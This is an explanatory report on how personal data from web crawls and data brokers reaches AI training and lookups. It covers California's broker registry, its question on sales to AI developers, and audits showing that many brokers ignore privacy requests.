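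The sample was one-thousandth of the collection, so the 168 documents found in it suggest about 168,000 in the whole. A count varies by chance by about its square root, in this case 13, or 13,000 when scaled up. The published range of 136,000 to 200,000 has a margin of about 2.5 times that. The researchers used a wider margin than the usual 1.96 times because they were making several estimates at once. The true number is probably higher, since keywords miss some résumés and not every real person has a public profile.

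Hong and colleagues then tested the face blurring by running a second detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original software had found none. The researchers looked at these and found real human faces in 854, which works out at roughly 109 million images across the whole collection. Most of the faces are small and many would be hard to recognise, but some are clear and appear beside the person's name.

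The résumés came mostly from Bing's image server, Pinterest and SlideShare, so the audit is evidence about personal data on the web in general, not about brokers. It still shows that filtering can fail even when the makers of a dataset try to protect privacy. A developer could block the best-known people-search sites by web address, which is much easier than finding every face, but this would miss copies on other sites.

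Deleting the original does not remove such copies either. In one case the researchers traced a military document containing a social security number to a social-media account in the name of the person on the document. CommonPool had taken the image from a different site, so it would have stayed in the collection even if the person had deleted the post. Links also stop working over time. By April 2025, 21.4% of the sample's images could no longer be downloaded, although their captions remained in the table.

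The law on this material is unsettled. Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption for publicly available information does not cover everything a crawler can reach. Posting a leaked database on a forum does not make it lawfully public. A crawler cannot determine who posted a page or whether they had the right to, so a developer that relies on the exemption is guessing whether much of its data qualifies.

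Unlike most purchased datasets, a crawled dataset links to its sources, but its users are harder to trace. The makers of CommonPool meant it for academic research, yet its licence allows commercial use, and people have downloaded it and its related datasets 2.2 million times. It is unclear which commercial models, if any, were trained on it. However, it overlaps substantially with its predecessor, LAION-5B, and the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

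### Companies' own scoring models

Insurers, lenders and advertisers train models too. These models are usually far smaller than a language model and predict one thing, such as whether a person will make a claim. A company trains one on facts about people, which a broker can supply, and on outcomes from its own records.

Suppose an animal charity writes to 100,000 people and 2,000 of them donate. It buys a broker's profiles of all 100,000 and finds that the broker lists 20,000 as dog owners. Of those, 1,000 donated, or 5%. Of the other 80,000, 1,000 donated, or 1.25%. The charity can fit a simple model in which *p* is the chance that a person donates and *d* is 1 for a dog owner and 0 for anyone else:

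ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = −4.37 + 1.425 × *d*

The charity can now use this formula to choose whom to write to next. The model consists of two numbers, both calculated from the 100,000 profiles. If one dog owner who donated asks for deletion and the charity retrains the model without that record, the 1.425 becomes 1.424. The deletion can keep the person off the next mailing list, but it barely changes the model. Real scoring models use hundreds of facts and can be more sensitive to individual records, but one person's effect is usually still small.

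In the GM case, brokers gave insurers reports on individual drivers. Using a driver's record to set that driver's premium does not train a model. Training happens when a company compares many drivers' records with their later claims to decide how much hard braking should count. An insurer can hardly choose a sensible weight unless someone has made this comparison, but public accounts of the case do not establish whose data was used.

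Brokers openly advertise lookalike modelling, in which they compare a client's customers with their own files and build a model that finds similar people. Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) notes that brokers' data can affect the adverts people see, the prices they pay, and whether they get a job or a loan. The Acxiom files that volunteers obtained include insurers and banks among the buyers, but do not show whether those companies trained models on the data or only looked up individual customers.

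A broker's licence can require a client to delete the profiles when the licence ends, but a model's weights are not profiles, so the client can probably keep using a model trained on them unless the contract mentions models. Regulators may not learn about this use of the data. Under SB 361, brokers report only whether they sold to developers of generative AI, and AB 2013 requires training-data summaries only from those developers. Neither rule covers an insurer that trains a pricing model on purchased profiles, even though its model may affect the people in those profiles more directly than a chatbot would.

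### Lookups while a model answers

An AI product can also use a broker's data without training on it. In 2025 Anthropic introduced connections that let Claude query outside financial databases, including those of PitchBook and Moody's, for customers with access to them. Both companies are on EPIC's list of nine. Such arrangements could explain why some brokers reported dealings with a generative AI developer, although brokers do not have to give their reasons.

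Anthropic treats lookups separately from training in its notice. It writes that it may obtain personal data from partners when it develops or delivers features like web search, for example in content that search providers return. A search can return a people-search page, so a chatbot may repeat someone's address even if the address was not in the model's training data.

A database provider has more control over lookups than over a file it has sold. It can log each query, refuse some of them and stop returning a person's record once they have asked for deletion. Its contract can also forbid customers from copying the database in bulk or training on it. But it cannot easily see what happens to an answer after the chatbot gives it.

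A broker record that a model looks up during a conversation can still reach the training data if the developer trains on that conversation. Anthropic lists conversations among its training sources if users have opted in or submitted them as feedback, or if it has flagged them for breaking its usage policy. The text of such a conversation may not show that a detail came from a broker. If a later model produced somebody's phone number, that person would have trouble telling whether the number came from the model's training data or from a lookup.

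## What broker registries show about sales to AI developers

Since January 2026, every data broker that registers in California has had to state whether it supplies data to developers of generative AI, and the state publishes the answers. These answers are the best public evidence of direct sales by brokers, but they are self-reported and limited to yes or no.

### How a broker registers

A business that met California's legal definition of a data broker at any time in the previous calendar year must register between 1 and 31 January, under the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations. A parent company and its subsidiary must register separately if both trade as brokers. The fee for 2026 was $6,000, and in August the agency voted to raise it to $9,500, according to WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026). The fees fund the registry and DROP, the state's deletion platform,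 where each broker must also open an account.

A company that becomes a broker partway through the year does not have to register until the following January, but it must start collecting deletion requests from DROP within 45 days. It also pays a fee, which falls from $6,000 if it starts in January to $500 if it starts in December.

California published brokers' 2026 answers on 24 March, the same day Bloomberg Law published *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). If the agency keeps to that schedule, a sale to an AI developer in February 2026 will not appear in the published answers until about March 2027. By then the developer could have trained and released a model using the data.

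The California Civil Code sets out what a broker must report:

- its name and addresses, and a link to a page that explains how people can use their privacy rights
- how many privacy requests it received
- whether it collects each of a dozen or so kinds of data, including contact details, account logins, government identity numbers, device identifiers, citizenship, union membership, sexual orientation, biometric data, precise location and data about minors
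- whether it sold or shared data with any of five kinds of recipient: foreign actors, the federal government, other state governments, law enforcement and developers of generative AI
- whether, and how far, certain credit, finance, insurance and health privacy laws apply to it

"Foreign actors" here means the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and organisations based in those countries or formed under their laws. A broker can also add its own explanation of how it collects data.

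An employee or agent who knows the broker's practices must file the answers and certify, under penalty of perjury, that they are true to the best of that person's knowledge. After 31 January the broker can update only its contact details and web addresses, and it can't withdraw its registration.

### The question about AI developers

A broker must state whether it sold "consumers’ data" to a "developer of a GenAI system or model", or shared it with one, in the past year. The Code defines such a developer as any business, person or other entity that "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies a GenAI system". A GenAI system is one that can generate content such as text, images, video or audio that resembles its training data.

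This definition covers many more companies than those that build the best-known models. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own letters may be a developer, depending on what "substantially modifies" means, which the Code does not explain. A shop that connects a chat window on its website to another company's model probably isn't one.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the question about sales to AI developers to SB 361 in June 2025. Until then the bill had covered only the kinds of data that brokers collect. In their analysis, *SB 361* (2025), the committee's staff called the lack of information about buyers "a significant gap" and argued that people who know where their data goes can make better use of their right to have it deleted. They were mainly worried about foreign buyers and the police, and gave no particular reason for including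 AI developers.

The committee's draft definition of a developer covered every kind of AI, but only systems meant for use by members of the public. The final version also covers systems a company builds for its own staff, but leaves out AI that does not generate content, such as an insurer's pricing model. The draft might not have covered pricing models either, because an insurer's customers don't use them directly.

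### The first answers

Stanford HAI counted 32 brokers that answered yes to the question about sales to AI developers. That is about 5.5% of the brokers registered in 2026, which number "over 580" according to a registration fee memo from CalPrivacy, also known as CPPA (CPPA, 2026). About 110 brokers, or 19%, reported collecting precise location data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026).

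More than 32 brokers should have answered yes if they took the question literally. Google and Meta develop generative AI and also run very large advertising businesses, so a broker that sells either company data for advertising has sold data to a developer of generative AI, even if the data is never used in a model. A transfer does not count as a sale when the company only processes the data on someone else's behalf, but that exception is unlikely to cover every such deal. Advertisers are brokers' main customers, so some brokers probably answered as though the question were only about AI training.

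Anyone can search CPPA's *Data Broker Registry* or download it as a spreadsheet. The nine brokers that EPIC named also reported sales to foreign actors. The table below shows what else those nine told the state and leaves out the other 23 brokers that answered yes.

| Broker | Sensitive data it reported collecting | Other buyers it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Brandwatch | None listed | Federal and state governments, law enforcement |
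| Clay | Account logins | None |
| MaxMind | None listed | Federal and state governments, law enforcement |
| Meltwater | Gender identity | Federal and state governments, law enforcement |
| Moody's | None listed | Federal and state governments, law enforcement |
| PitchBook | Gender identity | Federal and state governments, law enforcement |
| Similarweb | Government identity numbers, citizenship, gender identity | None |
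| Socialgist | None listed | None |
| Warmly | None listed | None |

All of these brokers except Socialgist also reported collecting personal information together with device identifiers. Socialgist, which sells forum posts, should have named its most common kinds of data instead, but according to the legal blog network LexBlog, the state does not publish that answer.

Five of the nine reported selling to every kind of recipient on the form. These are large suppliers with many kinds of customer, so some of their customers probably develop AI. Of the 33 brokers that reported selling to foreign actors, 27% also reported selling to AI developers, compared with about 4% of the rest. This may be because brokers with many kinds of customer are more likely to sell to both.

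Similarweb's answers are harder to understand, because a company that estimates website traffic has no obvious need for passport or social security numbers. It may have a product that uses them, or someone may have made a mistake on the form.

### What a yes leaves out

A broker that sold a chatbot start-up 200 business contacts for its sales staff to call would give the same registry answer about sales to AI developers as a broker that sold a leading AI developer 50 million household profiles to train a model.

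Neither has to name the buyer, describe the dataset, or say how many people it covered or why the buyer wanted it. The entries give only the year, so a single sale looks the same as a daily feed. EPIC made a similar complaint about the answers on foreign buyers.

The table above doesn't show what data each broker sold to AI developers, because brokers report the data they collect separately from the kinds of buyer they have and do not have to connect the two. For example, Clay collects account logins and reported selling to an AI developer, but the logins may not have been part of the sale.

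CalPrivacy could ask for more detail about sales to AI developers, since its form already asks for more about data covered by other laws. If a law such as the federal credit-reporting law covers some of a broker's data, the broker must describe the data and products concerned and estimate what proportion of the data it collects and sells falls under that law. A similar estimate for AI developers would at least distinguish a sale of 200 contacts from a sale of 50 million profiles.

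A broker can truthfully report no sales to AI developers even if its data reaches one through a training-data vendor, as long as the vendor is not a developer too. The vendor would have to report its own sale only if it counted as a broker, and vendors that remove people's names may not count as one.

The question also refers to "consumers' data" rather than "personal information", the term that Californian law defines. This makes it unclear whether a broker must report the sale of records from which it has removed identifying details.

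Oregon and Minnesota require companies to name their buyers, so a resident of either state could write to one of the 32 brokers and check the reply for AI developers. The reply would identify possible buyers, but it would not show whether any of them had trained a model on the data.

### How reliable the answers are

EPIC published its list of the 33 brokers on 25 March 2026. Within two days, seven of them (AggKnowledge, Aviato, Clay, Irys, Media.net, Persistent.id and Warmly) had told EPIC that they did not sell to foreign actors after all. Media.net also said that it did not collect precise location data, although it had reported that it did.

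An eighth company on the list, D/R Decision Resources, also got its answer wrong. In June, CalPrivacy's board fined it $10,800 for incorrectly describing its dealings with foreign actors (CPPA, *D/R Decision Resources, LLC*, 2026). About a quarter of the 33 answers therefore appear to have been wrong. The brokers may have taken "foreign actor" to mean any foreign customer, which is close to how the committee's draft of SB 361 defined a similar term.

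The answers about AI developers could be just as unreliable, though the evidence is indirect. EPIC reported no corrections to them, but brokers have less reason to make any. A broker that mistakenly reports foreign sales could face an investigation, because a federal law restricts sales of Americans' sensitive data to the same four countries. Selling data to an AI developer is generally legal, so a broker that mistakenly reported doing so might not bother to correct the answer.

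Brokers that wrongly deny selling to AI developers are probably a bigger problem than brokers that wrongly report doing so. EPIC pointed out that some brokers may have failed to report sales to foreign actors, and the same could be true of sales to AI developers. Outsiders can look into the brokers that answered yes, but they have no particular reason to investigate any one of the roughly 550 that answered no. If 2% of those 550 answers were wrong, 11 more brokers would be selling to AI developers, about a third more than the registry shows.

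Some brokers may also have left the question blank. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the agency had replaced missing request counts in the 2025 registry with zeros, so nobody could tell a broker with no requests from one that hadn't answered. If the agency treated blanks in the AI column similarly, a broker that skipped the question would appear to have answered no. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that brokers' disclosures are "far from complete".

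CalPrivacy has started to act on false registry entries. Yuan (2026) reported in July that three brokers had agreed to pay fines, in *Data brokers to pay first fines in Calif. over inaccurate registration information*. D/R Decision Resources may be one of them.

In September, CalPrivacy issued a warning to all brokers, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). A broker owes $200 for each day that incorrect information appears in the registry, even if the mistake was honest. The fine on D/R Decision Resources equals 54 days at that rate. A full year would cost $73,000, which is little compared with what some AI developers pay for data.

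In an example from CalPrivacy's warning, a broker gathers people's locations through tracking code in other companies' apps and websites. It sells some of its information to a start-up that is "designing the fastest chatbot on the market", and the start-up uses it in connection with a tool for the retail trade. CalPrivacy asks whether the start-up is a developer of generative AI but does not give the answer.

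A broker that sells location data to a start-up designing a chatbot is almost certainly selling to an AI developer, because designing a chatbot is enough to meet the definition of one, whatever the start-up does with the data. The same reasoning applies to a broker that sells advertising data to Google or Meta. CalPrivacy says its advisories do not interpret the law, so a broker could still dispute this.

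A broker that discovers a mistake after 31 January owes $200 a day while the wrong answer is public, but the regulations no longer let it change the answer. In practice the agency presumably accepts corrections, because otherwise the fine on D/R Decision Resources would have covered more than 54 days. It would help if the regulations said so, since a broker that expects to pay either way may choose not to report the mistake.

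Even the agency would find it difficult to detect a broker that falsely denies selling data to AI developers, because it would need to see the broker's sales records or the developer's purchase records, and neither is public. Independent audits of brokers begin in 2028 and could reveal some undisclosed sales if the auditors check registration answers as well as how brokers handle deletion requests.

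### Brokers that never register

Brokers that do not register do not answer the registry's questions. At a board meeting in May 2026, Michael Macko, CalPrivacy's head of enforcement, said, "I am not convinced that we have all of the data brokers". He added that his team was trying to work out how many were missing, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

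CPPA (2025), a September memo, counted about 530 registered brokers, some 50 fewer than in 2026. Part of the increase may come from brokers that should have registered earlier. In November 2025 the agency set up a team to investigate brokers, and it has brought cases against more than a dozen unregistered ones.

The best estimate of how many brokers are missing comes from a comparison of state registries by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025), a letter to California's regulators, describes the method:

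1. Between 4 and 8 April 2025, the researchers collected the registries of California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont. California had two, the current one and an older one that the Attorney General used to run.
2. They put the entries into a common format.
3. A program matched entries that seemed to belong to the same broker by comparing business names, email addresses and web domains.
4. The researchers checked the resulting list by hand.

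Researchers identified 750 brokers that had registered in at least one of four states, then counted how many were missing from each state's registry.

| State | Brokers not registered there | Share of the 750 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 291 | 39% |
| Vermont | 309 | 41% |
| Oregon | 475 | 63% |
| Texas | 524 | 70% |

These brokers have not necessarily broken the law. For example, a company registered in Texas that sells only Texans' data doesn't have to register in California, and a company that registered in Vermont in 2020 and then left the business doesn't have to register anywhere today. The Vermont and old California files go back to 2019, so the 750 probably include a fair number of companies that have left the business.

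*The Boundaries of Data Brokerage* (Francis, 2026) explains that states also define brokers differently. A retailer that resells records obtained elsewhere about its own customers is a broker in California. It may also be one in Texas, where the test is whether the company collected the data directly from the person. It is not one in Oregon, because the records are about its own customers. Texas also exempts many small companies. Such a retailer could therefore be in one state's registry and missing from another's without doing anything wrong.

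California was still adding to its 2025 registry in April, and by the time the researchers published their findings it had grown by nearly 100 entries to 522. Some of the 291 brokers missing from California's registry had probably registered by then. The matching program could also have counted a company twice if the company used different names and web addresses in different states, though the manual check should have caught many of these cases.

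However, the study cannot include brokers that have never registered in any state. These brokers are the hardest to find and may well have the most to hide. The two groups asked state regulators to investigate the gaps and said that brokers registered nowhere should remain a main target.

Nobody knows how many unregistered brokers sell to AI developers. If 100 brokers are missing from California's registry and sell to AI developers at the same rate as registered brokers, adding them would raise the number reporting such sales by only five or six. Applying that rate to them is little more than a guess, because companies that ignore the registration law may well differ from those that obey it.

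### What the newer state laws would add

New York is not among the seven states that had passed data broker laws by July 2026, according to Francis. Francis describes a question about AI developers only on California's registration form. Another registry would therefore help find brokers but would not necessarily reveal what they sell to AI companies.

New Jersey's registry will be much more expensive to join. Fees start at $5,000 for a company that sells data about fewer than 100,000 people and reach $1.5 million for one that sells data about more than 4.5 million. The largest brokers may stop selling New Jersey residents' data, or risk not registering.

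New Jersey's register of first parties that sell to brokers could show where some of the brokers' records come from. But a company doesn't have to register there for selling its customers' data directly to an AI developer, and such a sale wouldn't appear in California's registry either.

Texas's registry shows the whole list of brokers as soon as the page opens, while Oregon's requires several steps and search terms first. Vermont will publish its list as a spreadsheet under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The same law adopts California's definition of a direct relationship, which should make the two states' lists easier to compare.

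Vermont's new law may make sales to AI developers easier to trace than another registry would. Brokers in Vermont will have to get buyers to identify themselves and state what they want personal data for before handing it over. These are two of the main facts missing from California's registry. A buyer could still lie or give a vague purpose such as "product development", but an investigator who asked a broker about a sale to an AI developer could expect to find a name and a stated purpose on file.

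## How well requests to individual brokers have worked

California's registry lists brokers but does not show what each one holds about a particular person, so residents who want to know have to ask each broker separately. Two research teams have tested such requests, and both found that a large share of brokers ignore them or make them hard to send. DROP now handles deletions and opt-outs for all registered brokers at once, but anyone who wants to see or correct a record still has to contact the broker that holds it.

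### What a Californian can ask of a broker

The CCPA gives residents five main rights against a broker. The California Attorney General's guide and the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations set out how they work:

| Right | What the broker must do | Deadline | Can it demand proof of identity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Disclose what it has collected, and the categories of its sources and buyers | 45 days, or 90 if it gives notice | Yes |
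| Delete | Erase the data it collected from the person | 45 days, or 90 if it gives notice | Yes |
| Correct | Fix wrong information and keep it fixed | 45 days, or 90 if it gives notice | Yes |
| Opt out | Stop selling and sharing the person's data | 15 business days | No |
| Limit | Use sensitive data, such as precise location, only for limited purposes | 15 business days | No |

To learn which categories of data a broker holds, a person typically has to supply two details that match its records. To see the records themselves, they need three matching details and a declaration signed under penalty of perjury. These requirements are hard to meet when the broker holds few identifying details. For example, a company that identifies a phone only by its advertising identifier has no name or address to check against the owner's.

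The right to correct is useful because a person's word may be enough to show that a fact is wrong if the broker bought it and has no documents to support it. Since January 2026, the broker must also either name the company that supplied the mistake or tell that company about it, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's summary of the new rules. Denise could therefore get the diabetes entry removed and might learn who sold the warranty card. But if the broker chooses to contact the source itself, she would not learn where the entry came from.

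Opting out is the simplest request. A person can click a link on the broker's website or turn on a browser signal, such as Global Privacy Control, that makes the request automatically on every site they visit. Browsers will have to offer such a signal from January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*. The signal works well against companies whose sites the person visits, but it doesn't reach a broker that bought their loyalty-card records from a supermarket.

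### The Irvine test: asking every broker

Computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, tried to send a right-to-know request to every broker on California's 2024 registry, which had 543 entries (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*). One member of the team, a California resident since 2021, made all the requests in their own name between late 2024 and early 2025. The team asked for access instead of deletion because a broker can claim to have deleted a record it never had, while an access request should at least make the broker search its files.

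For each broker, the researcher opened its home page, started a timer, found the privacy policy and followed the instructions there. Most brokers wanted requests sent by email or web form, and seven could be reached only by phone. The researcher supplied any proof of identity required, and the team recorded what the broker asked for, when it replied and what it sent.

The team left 89 of the 543 entries out of its analysis. Fifty were duplicates, and 29 belonged to brokers that it could not contact by any lawful method, for example because their websites were down or their email addresses did not work. Most of the other ten belonged to brokers that required information the researcher did not have. This left 454 brokers.

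Of these, 195, or 43%, never answered. Another 51.5% answered within the 45-day limit and about 5% answered late. The share that failed to answer rises to 46% if it includes the 29 brokers that the team could not contact. Sixty-nine of the brokers that never answered had confirmed that they received the request. Among brokers with a web form, 71.5% answered, compared with 42% of those that offered only an email address. The phone calls mostly failed, and van Kempen described some of the staff who answered them as "clueless or poorly trained" (Bell, 2025, *UC Irvine Probe into State Data Brokers Raises Legal and Privacy Concerns*).

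Only 22 brokers sent any information about the researcher, and much of it was trivial. Six sent a copy of a public LinkedIn profile, and five returned details they had probably taken from the request itself. Two sent sensitive records, one a credit report and the other a car insurance history.

Most of the brokers that replied said they had no data on the researcher. Some may have been right, since the researcher had lived in California for only a few years. But the law lets a broker leave out publicly available information and, unless the person asks for more, anything it collected more than a year earlier. A broker that files its records by advertising identifier may also fail to find someone who writes in with a name and an email address. The researchers had no way to check whether the replies were accurate. One broker offered the researcher's exact address as an answer in its identity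 quiz, so it clearly had a record, but it never replied to the request.

The brokers collected a good deal of personal information through the requests. Nearly all of them asked for a name and an email address, 42% asked for some or all of a home address and 23% asked for a phone number. Forty-five asked for something that the CCPA treats as sensitive, such as a social security number, an identity document or a selfie. Six brokers received the researcher's full social security number, and four of them never replied. Others asked for a list of recently visited places or a supermarket loyalty number. One replied that "we never had this information until receiving it" in the request. Four brokers added the researcher's address to their marketing lists, which the CCPA forbids.

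Sending the requests took almost ten hours, or 79 seconds per broker, not counting time spent on follow-up questions and reading replies. That time covers only one of the five rights, and a researcher with a prepared email template is probably faster than most people.

All the requests came from one person, so the study can't show how much information brokers hold about Californians in general. The response rate is more reliable, because a broker has to reply even if it holds nothing about the person. It probably overstates how well the industry as a whole responds, since the study left out brokers that never registered.

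### The Stanford audit: what brokers publish and how their forms work

Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the 522 brokers on the 2025 registry. They checked whether brokers published the figures the law requires, then tested how easily a person could make a request. They submitted some requests but did not measure how many brokers answered.

By 1 July each year, a broker must publish how many requests it received in the previous calendar year. It must give separate figures for requests to delete, to opt out, to limit sensitive data, to know what it collects and to know what it sells. It must also publish how many requests it granted and denied and how long it took to respond. The researchers saved every broker's privacy policy in June 2025 and again 45 days after the deadline.

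After the deadline, only 9.2% of brokers, or about 48, had published everything, and 45% had published nothing. Brokers reported most often on the rights to delete and opt out, but only 53% gave a figure for those.

The published figures are also unreliable. At 7% of brokers, the requests granted and denied did not add up to the total. The researchers later compared the figures with those in the 2026 registry, which cover the same year and should be identical. Of the 457 brokers they could match, 27 had the same numbers in both.

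For the second part, the team examined the request processes of 250 brokers. It chose them in groups so that brokers with few requests and brokers with many would both be well represented:

1. The 238 brokers that reported no requests figures formed one group, from which the team picked 50 at random.
2. The other 284 brokers formed four groups of 71, ranked by the number of requests they reported. The team picked 50 from each.
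3. The team then weighted the results. Each sampled broker in the first group stands for almost five brokers (238 ÷ 50), and each of the others stands for about 1.4 (71 ÷ 50).

Without the weights, the results would lean towards brokers that publish their figures, and those brokers tend to have better request processes. A sample like this has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points for a result near 50%.

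| Problem | Share of brokers |
|---|---|
| No way to use at least one of the rights | 43% |
| A separate or repeated form for each right | 43% |
| Identity checks for requests that must not require them | 37% |
| Unnecessary text to search or scroll through | 30% |
| A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors | 21% |
| A demand for sensitive or hard-to-find details | 20% |
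| A broken link, email address or phone number | 10% |

The researchers call separate forms, puzzles and demands for difficult details friction, and 64% of brokers had at least one of the three. One broker required eight CAPTCHAs in a row for a single opt-out request. Most brokers offered the most familiar rights, with 92% letting people ask what data they collect, 88% accepting deletion requests and 84% accepting opt-outs. The missing rights were therefore probably more often the rights to correct data and to limit the use of sensitive data.

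Brokers that publish figures report granting more than 80% of most kinds of request, and 73% of requests to know. These Stanford rates seem to conflict with the Irvine result because they describe a different group of brokers. The rates come from brokers that chose to obey the publication rule, which are probably the ones that take requests seriously. They also rely on the brokers' own counts, and a broker that never reads its privacy inbox may not count the emails in it.

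Gueorguieva and colleagues list several limits of their own:

- **Timing.** The second check came soon after the deadline, and some brokers may still have been preparing their figures. The researchers reply that brokers had known about the rule for more than three years.
- **A strict test.** A broker that published four of the five kinds of figure failed. The results for single rights are less harsh, but they are still close to 50% at best.
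- **What the study measured.** Publishing request counts may matter less than other duties. A broker could publish nothing and still delete every record on request.
- **Security.** Some friction comes from checking identity, which can protect people.
- **Cause.** Subsidiaries of larger companies were more likely to publish figures, but the data cannot show why.
- **Date.** The study describes the system before the state's single request platform opened.

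The third limit matters most for anyone trying to trace personal data. The 9% figure measures only whether brokers published their request counts, though it is often used as a measure of how many obey privacy law. The 43% that lacked at least one right is better evidence of how brokers treat the people in their files.

California law gives brokers little reason to improve. It sets no fine for failing to publish the figures, and people whose requests go unanswered cannot sue. They can only complain to the Attorney General or CalPrivacy.

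### Why brokers ask for proof of identity

The usual reason for identity checks is to keep a broker from giving someone's file to a stranger. Earlier studies cited by van Kempen and colleagues showed that an impostor could obtain another person's data with an access request, because the details companies use as proof are often public. The two brokers in the Irvine test that held the most sensitive records asked for more proof than most and mailed their replies to the researcher's home, which seems a sensible way to treat a credit report.

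Even so, one of those replies exposed someone else's personal data. The car insurance file included the researcher's housemate, whose driving licence number appeared twice. The broker had hidden the first five of its eight characters in one place and the last four in the other, so the researcher could read seven of them. A stricter identity check would not have prevented this, because the reply went to the right person.

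The justification for identity checks is much weaker for opt-outs. If an impostor opted Denise out of the sale of her data, she would lose very little, which is presumably why the regulations forbid identity checks for these requests. A broker may ask for her name but not for a photograph of her with her driving licence. In March 2026 CalPrivacy's board fined Ford, a first party rather than a broker, $375,703 for making people verify their identity before they could opt out.

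Brokers that sell fraud checks could object that criminals would use privacy requests to hide. Identity checks would not prevent this, because a criminal who asks a broker to remove his own record is telling the truth about who he is. Instead, the law lets companies refuse to delete data they need for certain security purposes.

Privacy researcher Justin Sherman thinks many brokers use identity checks mainly to discourage people. He told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of registered data brokers ignore user requests around personal data*) that some brokers "will sell to basically anybody" but become strict when a person objects. The audits fit this view better than the security argument, because 37% of brokers demanded proof of identity where the law forbids it. But the audits don't show intent, and some brokers may use the same form for every type of privacy request.

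Van Kempen and colleagues argue that there is no perfect way to verify identity, since asking for more proof makes a broker harder to deceive but means it collects more personal data. The regulations offer a reasonable compromise. The broker must first compare the details the person has already supplied with its own records, and it may ask for more only if it still can't tell who they are. It must then delete the extra details as soon as practical. A broker that finds no record under the name and email address could stop there, without asking for a social security number.

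### What a perfect request would still miss

Even if Denise contacted every broker on the registry and each one did exactly what the law requires, some of her data would remain in use.

**Brokers she doesn't know about.** She cannot write to a broker that has never registered, and some registered brokers are hard to recognise. CalPrivacy warned in December 2025 that some use trade names or websites that do not appear in their registration. The Stanford researchers found companies with nearly identical privacy policies that did not mention each other, which may mean one business is operating under several names.

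The CCPA's deletion right covers only data that a business "has collected from the consumer" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*). Denise never gave the broker the records of her supermarket purchases, so it could refuse to delete them. She could still opt out, which would stop the broker from selling the records but not from keeping them.

**Exempt data.** The CCPA leaves out several kinds of data that other laws cover:

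- **Credit.** Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has regulated reports that companies use to decide whether a person gets credit, insurance or a job.
- **Finance.** The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers the customer records of banks and other financial companies.
- **Insurance.** A Californian law covers certain information that insurers collect.
- **Health.** Federal and state law cover medical records held by hospitals, doctors and health insurers.

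In the 2025 registry, 4% of brokers reported being covered by the credit law, 5% by the finance law and 6% by the federal health law. These few brokers may hold a large share of the records, because a single credit bureau has files on most American adults.

The exemptions depend mostly on how a company obtained and uses the data, not on what the data is about. Denise's hospital record is exempt, for example, but a broker's guess that she has diabetes is not. An address is exempt in a credit report but not in a credit bureau's marketing list. A person can therefore get a full answer from a company about one of its databases and nothing about another. Federal regulators proposed applying the credit law to more brokers but withdrew the proposal in May 2025, as Francis notes.

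**Public records.** Brokers do not have to delete a home address that comes from a property register. Defenders of the trade point out that anyone could find it at a courthouse. In *The head of the California Privacy Protection Agency on the future*, The Record put this argument to Tom Kemp, the agency's head, after a killing in Minnesota. He answered that there was "a fundamental difference" between getting the address from a broker and having to drive somewhere for the record. He has a point, because most of the danger comes from brokers gathering the records in advance and attaching them to a name.

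New Jersey's Daniel's Law lets judges, police officers, child protection investigators and their families demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, and sue if they refuse. California gives officials and some victims of abuse a similar right against websites. Connecticut's new broker law applies to everyone, and its exemption for public information does not cover profiles that a company builds by combining government records.

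A business that deletes a person's data must also tell any companies that bought the data to delete it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty is part of the same deletion right, so it probably doesn't apply to records that the broker bought from someone else. If a buyer has already trained a model on the data, deleting the purchased file doesn't change the model.

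A broker can also comply with a deletion request by removing identifying details from the record or merging it into statistics. The result no longer counts as personal information, so the broker may keep selling it, including to AI developers. Denise's purchase history could still end up in a training dataset after the broker confirmed that it had met her request.

### Opting out compared with needing a legal basis

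These gaps matter because California allows a broker to collect and sell an adult's data until that person objects, and few people do. Among brokers that published figures, the median received 3,268 requests in 2024. Even if each came from a different Californian, that would be about one resident in 12,000. Some brokers received millions of requests, probably in part because services such as DeleteMe and Consumer Reports' Permission Slip send them in bulk.

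Apple's experience suggests that the low numbers don't mean people are indifferent. Few iPhone owners limited advertising tracking when they had to find the option in the phone's settings. Many more refused tracking after Apple made each app ask for permission when it first opened.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, starts from the opposite position to California's. A company may not use personal data at all unless it has one of six legal bases. Only two of them are of much use to a broker:

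- **Consent.** The person must agree freely to a specific use, and must be able to withdraw later.
- **Legitimate interests.** The company must have a genuine reason to use the data, must need the data for it, and must show that the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

A company that gets personal data from a source other than the person it describes must normally tell that person within a month. If brokers followed this rule fully, Denise would receive a notice from each company that bought her supermarket records, and she could object to marketing without giving a reason.

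The GDPR is therefore stricter than an opt-out law but looser than a rule that always requires consent. Under its preamble, preventing fraud is a legitimate interest and direct marketing may be one, so brokers can argue that they don't need people's consent to continue. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, some legal scholars nevertheless think the brokers' business model is incompatible with the GDPR.

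The law has not stopped the trade. The GDPR has no special rules for brokers, and national regulators have mostly investigated them one at a time, after complaints. They have struggled to find out what brokers do with the data. Cases can also be hard to win, as happened in Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator ordered Experian in 2020 to change how it handled people's data for marketing. A tribunal overturned most of the order in 2023, accepting that Experian could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and the regulator lost its appeal in 2024.

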